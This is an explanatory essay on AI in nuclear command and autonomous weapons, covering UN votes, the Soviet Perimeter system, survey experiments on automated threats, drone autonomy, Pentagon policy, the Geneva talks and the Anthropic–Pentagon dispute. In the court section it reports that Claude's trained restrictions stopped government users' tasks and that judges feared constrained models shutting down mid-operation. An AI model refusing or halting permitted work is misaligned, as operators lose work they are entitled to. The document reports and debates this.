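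In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that international agreements should not rely on phrases such as "meaningful human control", because international law does not clearly define them. The complaint is fair, but Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer.

North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point. "Automatically" might mean that a computer would launch the strike, or that officers would carry out standing orders without waiting for the leader.

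### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 countries voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

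These votes don't show that the governments want machines to launch missiles. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems, which is much broader than control of the launch decision. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other countries voluntarily how they carry out those policies. A government could be willing to publish such a policy but dislike the request to share how it is carried out. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

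The American position has also become less cooperative. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, points out that the first draft of an earlier American initiative, a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the current version does not mention it.

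On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had boycotted the UN conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). In October, India's delegate had repeated at the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

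### Whether anyone could check

Arms control has usually limited things that other countries can count. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes a freeze on missile launchers and bombers partly because governments could check it from a distance. But satellite images cannot show whether a program has permission to send a launch order. Foreign inspectors could examine the software, but what they learned might help their own country attack it, and the owner could install a different version after they left. Even an honest inspection in peacetime would prove little, because a country might keep an automatic system switched off for decades and turn it on during a crisis.

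Kimball's most practical suggestion is to keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. Inspectors would find it easier to confirm that there was no connection than to understand what a large model might do. They would still need to enter some of the world's most secret buildings, which no nuclear power has offered to allow. Kimball also wants governments to report regularly to a group of international experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Such reports could reveal disagreements about what the pledges mean, but they would not reveal whether a government had lied.

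A government's promise to keep nuclear launch decisions with people can influence its own military and contractors even if other countries can't verify it. An American officer who objects to a proposed system can cite the president's policy and an act of Congress, and a contractor is less likely to propose one that both prohibit. But a president can rewrite the policy, and rivals will plan for the possibility that the promise is false.

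### Why Singer expects leaders to keep the decision

Singer thinks the promises matter less than the interests of the people making them. He argues that no government is ever likely to delegate nuclear launch to AI, because the decision is political and leaders won't give up the most important choice of their lives. Most of them trust their own judgement. They wouldn't let an AI system pick a Supreme Court justice, he writes, so they would hardly let one start a nuclear war. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily to keep the decision with people because neither would ever have considered giving it to AI.

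Singer expects that proposing to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI would end a politician's career in a democracy. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders have a different reason to refuse, which is that they don't like to share power with anyone. China's rules give operational authority over nuclear weapons to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer also mentions a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

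Singer's technical grounds include the lack of training data and how easily an enemy can deceive AI. He adds that armed forces have little use for an AI system that decides on nuclear strikes. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped American and Israeli forces find targets that moved and hid, attack them, and check the results, thousands of times over. Singer contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

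Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But according to Kimball, the commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was now integral to his command's mission because it helped to interpret vast streams of data. Both statements can be true, since analysing data for the command is different from deciding on a launch.

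Singer's political argument is convincing for a first strike, when the leader is alive and has time to think, but much weaker for retaliation. A reader replying to his essay online pointed out that the Soviet Union had already built a largely automatic system for retaliation. A ruler who guards his power loses none of it to a machine that acts only after he is dead, and he may like the idea that his killers would die too. The public also cannot punish a decision that officials keep secret, as they often do with nuclear procedures.

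### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders built Perimeter, also called Perimetr or Dead Hand, in case a strike killed them before they could give an order. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

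*Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes the last step slightly differently. In its account, three officers in the bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all remaining missiles. Some reports suggest the system is still in place.

A person had to activate the system, and officers had to launch the rockets at the end. Between those steps, the system automatically determined who had the right to order a launch. The officers received formal authority but had little information beyond what the system provided, and they would probably believe that an enemy had destroyed their government.

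Some of the pledges exclude so little that they could allow a system like Perimeter. The officers in its bunker put a human in the loop, and Russia could say that human judgement plays a decisive role. The American commitment would be harder to reconcile with such a system because it refers to the president's own decisions, although a lawyer might argue that the president decided by switching it on.

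Perimeter was in some ways safer than a policy of launching on warning. It required evidence of an explosion, so the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1983 could not have satisfied its conditions by themselves. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate would also have had less reason to launch in a hurry on a doubtful warning. But its conditions were not fully independent, because an accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near the capital might have both set off the sensors and cut the link.

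The fear that led Soviet generals to Perimeter also appears in war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist. Her players face a threat to their nuclear command system. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay republished by Reader Supported News, reports her saying that players who feared losing command wanted to automate launch completely surprisingly often. Others gave officers at the missile sites the right to decide. The games are short and stressful, and players seldom explain how their automatic system would work, so the results show their impulses more than considered policy. Two American specialists have nevertheless proposed a permanent system out of the same fear.

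The temptation to automate launch decisions should be greatest for a country with few weapons, no submarines sure to survive an attack, and a leader whom enemies might find and kill. North Korea fits that description better than the United States, and it is also the country that has spoken of an automatic strike.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Perimeter was intended for defence, but an automatic system could also help a country take something from its neighbours by making its nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are otherwise hard to believe, because a country that carried one out against another nuclear power would probably be destroyed. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver must then swerve to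 avoid a crash.

Handing the launch decision to a computer that doesn't account for the damage from retaliation could have the same effect. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments to test whether this would make a threat more effective, and also described them for general readers in August 2026.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

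The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which might have exaggerated the effect. The third, in October 2024, showed both versions in random order to 117 members of parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of parliament |
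|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower | No clear difference | Down about 9 points |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed Britain defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was ordinary. But between 42% and 47% supported defying him in either case.

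The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Nine points in a group of 117 is about ten or eleven people, and those people became less willing to fight even though the group as a whole did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down in an unprecedented situation. The study did not test either explanation separately.

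MPs who saw both versions might also have wanted their two sets of answers to look consistent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, mentions this pressure in its comparison of automated and ambiguous threats. It would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. But comparing the two versions directly could also have let the MPs guess what the researchers were looking for.

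The scenario also removed doubt about whether the machine exists, which is the greatest obstacle to such a threat. In a real crisis, NATO would have to decide whether Putin had given up control or kept a way to stop the launch. Rivals would find his threat as hard to verify as a promise of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even some chance of a working system could make a threat more credible, but they did not measure how much of the effect would remain if rivals doubted the system existed.

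An invented example shows why a threat that works better can still be a terrible idea. Suppose NATO has a 45% chance of defying an ordinary threat, and Putin would then carry it out one time in ten. The chance of a nuclear attack is 4.5%:

0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045

Now suppose that automation lowers the chance of defiance to 36%, but the machine always carries out the threat. The chance of an attack is 36%:

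0.36 × 1 = 0.36

An aggressor that automates its launch decisions gets its way more often but is eight times as likely to start a nuclear war, even before counting accidents. It would do better still by only pretending to automate, if the other side believed it. These calculations give a careful leader good reasons not to automate, but a leader who expects to lose power or a war may accept the risk.

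Singer is therefore probably right that most leaders will keep the decision to start a nuclear war for themselves. The evidence is less reassuring about automatic retaliation, and none of the pledges includes a way for other countries to find out in time if a desperate government changes its mind.

### When AI finds the submarines

AI can make nuclear war more likely even if every government keeps its promise to leave launch decisions to people, because it can threaten the weapons that allow leaders to wait before launching. The case against rushing a launch depends heavily on submarines, which could retaliate after almost any attack. Mobile missile launchers serve the same purpose on land, and both survive mainly because enemies can't find them.

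Modern War Institute describes how very advanced AI might change that. It could combine many kinds of sensor data to detect a submarine from tiny disturbances in water temperature or in its wake. It could also search satellite images continuously for mobile launchers. None of this would require giving the AI authority over a weapon, because an analyst could read its report and a human could make every decision that followed.

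Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 5% chance of knowing where each one is at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the enemy can locate all four only about once in 160,000 times. If better AI raises the chance for each submarine to 50%, the figure becomes one in 16:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

If an enemy had a 90% chance of locating each of four submarines, it would know where all four were about two-thirds of the time. The real risk could be higher, because a method that finds one submarine may also find others of the same class. A country that keeps only one submarine at sea lacks the protection of having several.

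Even at one in 16, an attack would be reckless, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But the submarines' owner doesn't know the enemy's figure. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis. They add that AI might help to build a missile defence that no warhead could get through, which would raise the same fear. A government that stopped trusting its submarines because a rival had become better at detecting them would also have a stronger reason to launch on warning, or to delegate authority by building its own Perimeter.

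The search may never become so one-sided. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who hide as well as those who look. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate a submarine's sound, and false images could mislead a system that searches satellite data. An attacker who couldn't tell decoys from submarines might hesitate to strike. But the same deception could make each government less sure of the military balance and lead it to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Outsiders can't reliably estimate who is ahead, since the sea is large and the best detection methods are secret.

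### Attacks on networks, lost minutes and wrong beliefs

AI could also help an attacker break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. Kimball worries especially about the Pentagon's plans to connect the command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. If an enemy attacks a shared network to slow down conventional air strikes, the defenders may think the enemy is trying to stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to use those weapons while they still can, although the attacker never intended to threaten them.

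Singer puts more weight on lost time. Boost-glide weapons separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target. They are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-enabled navigation helps them avoid defences and get closer before sensors detect them. That leaves leaders fewer minutes to respond, and Singer notes that people under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to reject them.

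His argument needs qualifying for countries with good satellites. A boost-glide weapon still starts on a rocket, so infrared satellites can detect the launch. The warning crew would then have more trouble working out where the weapon was going and have to wait longer for the radar check that helps expose false alarms.

Leaders can also misjudge each other without any attack on their sensors. Governments can count missiles and bombers, but they can't easily measure what a rival's AI can do or predict how it would perform in battle. Singer compares the present with the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He adds that before the First World War, many planners thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first, but in the war they mostly helped defenders.

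Singer fears that the race for AI makes such mistakes more dangerous because leaders see second place as defeat. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700. He doubts that either government would feel safe with 16% of its rival's AI capability. A leader who expects, rightly or wrongly, to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight early. AI could also reduce some of these errors. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might provide better information and help monitor arms control agreements.

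Singer would spend less effort on pledges about AI and nuclear launch, which he considers largely symbolic, and more on limiting hypersonic weapons. Kimball wants both firm rules for human control and an end to plans that depend on prompt retaliation. Ending those plans would do more than the rules in a crisis caused by bad information, because a president who had no plan to launch within minutes could take time to check the information. This would still require confidence that some weapons would survive an attack. Neither man proposes a way to limit the search for submarines, which navies carry out in secret and would continue for other military reasons.

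## Whether limits on autonomous weapons will hold

A president gives up very little by keeping nuclear launch decisions away from machines. The decision is his own and may never arise, and he can wait if some of his weapons would survive an attack. Armies, by contrast, constantly choose targets for conventional weapons such as drones, often at low ranks, and a soldier who waits may lose the target or be killed. Leaders also lose no personal power when software selects a truck as a target, so Singer's political reason for expecting them to keep nuclear decisions doesn't apply to these weapons.

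Armies can also survive their mistakes with autonomous weapons, and they can build a record of real use, which nuclear launch systems lack. An army at war can gather data from thousands of drone strikes in a few months, and if the drones perform well, officers will ask why a person still has to approve each strike.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

A pilot on the ground usually flies a drone over a radio link, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A jammer blocks the link with radio noise. Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, and links often fail near the target, where the enemy's jammers are closest and the drone may fly too low for its signal to get through. One remedy is software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone the rest of the way.

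Hypothetical prices illustrate how strong the incentive is to use autonomous drones. Suppose a drone costs $500 and jamming stops eight in ten from hitting their targets, so each hit costs $2,500. If $100 of extra electronics to run autonomous software lets seven in ten hit, each hit costs about $860. An army that banned the software would pay almost three times as much per hit.

The pilot in this example still chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. How much authority passes to the machine depends on where the jamming starts. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, and the truck the pilot marked will probably still be there. If the link fails 10 kilometres away, the drone flies alone for more than eight minutes. It must then turn back, attack a fixed point on the map, or look for a target itself.

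An army can keep its drones under human control despite radio jamming, rather than letting them find and attack targets on their own. Both sides in Ukraine use some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so human control is harder to preserve on long flights.

Speed is a better reason for autonomy in defence than in attack. A ship's crew can't choose when a missile arrives, but an attacker can often choose when to fire and may have time to check the target again. That difference shrinks if both sides automate, because attackers then also have to react to machines.

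Large numbers of drones put a different kind of pressure on human approval. If 200 drones reach their targets over ten minutes and each approval takes 15 seconds, one officer can handle 40 of them and five officers can handle them all, which most armies could manage. If each approval includes two minutes of real checking, the army needs 40 officers. An army short of people will be tempted to approve attacks without checking them.

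Low cost makes it possible to use drones in large numbers. They cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Cheap weapons also spread beyond governments. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that criminals and armed groups could increasingly get autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit them. A ban might stop factories from mass-producing such weapons, but it would do less to stop people from assembling them from a hobby drone, a camera and free software.

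### What is known about their use

The 70% figure covers all drones, many of which people fly by remote control, so it doesn't measure how often machines choose whom to attack. Much of the confusion about killer robots in Ukraine comes from treating every drone as autonomous.

Some uses of autonomy in weapons are well established, including ship-defence guns, the radar-hunting Harpy and, in Ukraine, drones that finish an attack a pilot began. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous.

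There is much less evidence that drones have chosen human targets by themselves. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but it has an interest in making its product sound advanced. UN investigators, who had no such commercial interest, described the Kargu-2's use in Libya, but whether it acted alone is still disputed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report of concern about weapons with autonomous features in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Those features and the amount of human oversight vary widely.

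Activists quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. That seems plausible, but it is hard to confirm for any particular attack because wreckage and video rarely show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Investigators would need the drone's own records or testimony from the unit that set its mode, and an army at war rarely shares either.

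### What American policy allows

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, including those that attack people, but it requires a special review for most of them. Senior civilian officials and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

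This procedure can stop a badly designed weapon, but it can't do much if the Pentagon as a whole changes its mind, because the officials who review the weapons also help make the policy. Such a change may be under way. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

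The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it contains no such guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. However, the official's claim is true only if older automation, such as the software in ship-defence guns, doesn't count as AI.

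Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, dates the White House's order to early June, so the 90-day deadline for updating the directive would have passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces. The United States has only 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An organisation set up to supply these weapons will tend to argue for using them.

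Hegseth's speech also mixed up the worry about AI control of weapons with the worry about AI intelligence. He credited "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and modern manufacturing, with making cheap, precise strikes possible, but a drone doesn't need superintelligence to follow a truck.

### Two more years in Geneva

Countries that want international rules have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

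The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and this time they had a text to work from. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

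Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries favoured binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that Russian objections about procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings early in the week.

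The conference was due to finish on 20 November, but the delegates negotiated through the night before agreeing that the expert group should develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, A News reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before.

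The parties have promised to write a text, which goes further than their earlier promises. But they still need consensus to adopt a treaty, so a government that blocked one in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Ukraine has about as strong a reason as any country to want drones that keep working under jamming. Its position may show that an army under attack can accept limits, particularly if they still allow autonomous attacks on tanks and missiles. Ukraine may also have seen little risk in backing a protocol it expected Russia to block.

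Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. No single country could then veto it, but the countries building the most advanced weapons could stay out. Members may also leave such a treaty when they feel threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) withdrew from the landmine ban. Most members stayed, so the ban still limits many armies, but it no longer binds some of the countries that most expected to need mines.

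The rules most likely to last are probably those that weaken armies least. The Red Cross wants governments to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. An army could obey a ban on targeting people and still let a drone attack a tank after it loses contact with its operator. But soldiers ride in tanks, and software that recognises tanks can often learn to recognise people, so outsiders would struggle to check whether an army was complying.

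### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a relationship that worked well for some time under these terms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

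That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

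Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

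On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The next day American forces began striking Iran, aided by targeting software that used Claude. The disputed terms did not forbid this use, because people approved the targets. The two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

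Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found the measures illegal |
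| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin made both California rulings. In March she found Anthropic likely to win on three grounds, including retaliation for its speech, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. By August she had seen the government's evidence and considered it slim. The entire rationale was in a four-page memo. The government's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The remaining reason was distrust of a company that had criticised the Pentagon in the press. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not punish one for its views.

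In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the designation before it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In their view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Claude might not work when needed.

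Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress had not meant the law for such a case. She thought the law was for threats like foreign sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly built safety limits into its product.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before Katsas covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that whether the second law applied depended on what Anthropic did, not on its reasons. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they disagreed with Lin about motive, concluding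 that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions.

Their accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon is already running, but before delivery it influences what the model will refuse to do. The Pentagon tests each new model, and tests can miss things, but that risk applies to every AI company's models. A supplier that states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one that doesn't.

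On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the rest of the government may use it.

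### Three questions in one dispute

In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon hardly disagreed about whether AI is good enough to control weapons. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Hegseth found Anthropic's concerns understandable and that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. Neither court had to decide how well Claude would choose targets.

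The judges did worry about another kind of unreliability. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei feared that a model would fire at the wrong target. Both failures can kill people, and training a model to be more cautious might make wrong targeting less likely but unexpected shutdowns more likely, much as safeguards on nuclear weapons can make a legitimate order harder to carry out.

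Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon ruled out ever letting a machine decide to kill. Amodei's main objection would no longer apply if the models and guardrails became good enough, and Pentagon doctrine allows for the possibility of full autonomy. Neither party really represented people who reject killing by machine on grounds of dignity. A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although the company had not adopted the popes' position that no machine should ever decide to kill.

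The underlying dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over who sets the limit. The Pentagon's case is strong in one respect, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and few people would want a commander to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle. Michael claimed that Anthropic had proposed something close to this in December 2025, when its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But an exception that depends on a phone call would be nearly useless against an incoming missile, and it would give a private company real authority over the response.

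Anthropic answered that it claimed no right to direct the armed forces, only the right to decline to sell its product for two purposes. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, by refusing, Anthropic withholds Claude but leaves the Pentagon free to build the weapon some other way.

That freedom also makes a supplier's refusal a weak limit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. A new owner or chief executive could drop Anthropic's terms. The software that guides a small drone to a truck also isn't a frontier model. Still, the refusal may have slowed the use of one very capable model in weapons, and it made public an argument that officials would otherwise have had in private.

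The Pentagon's alternative, "all lawful uses", is only as strict as the law. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, whether by people or machines, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite, and the Geneva talks may not produce binding rules. A promise to use AI lawfully therefore lets the Pentagon decide, within the laws of war, how much a machine may do. Congress could change that by writing a limit into law, which would apply to every supplier, whatever it was willing to sell.
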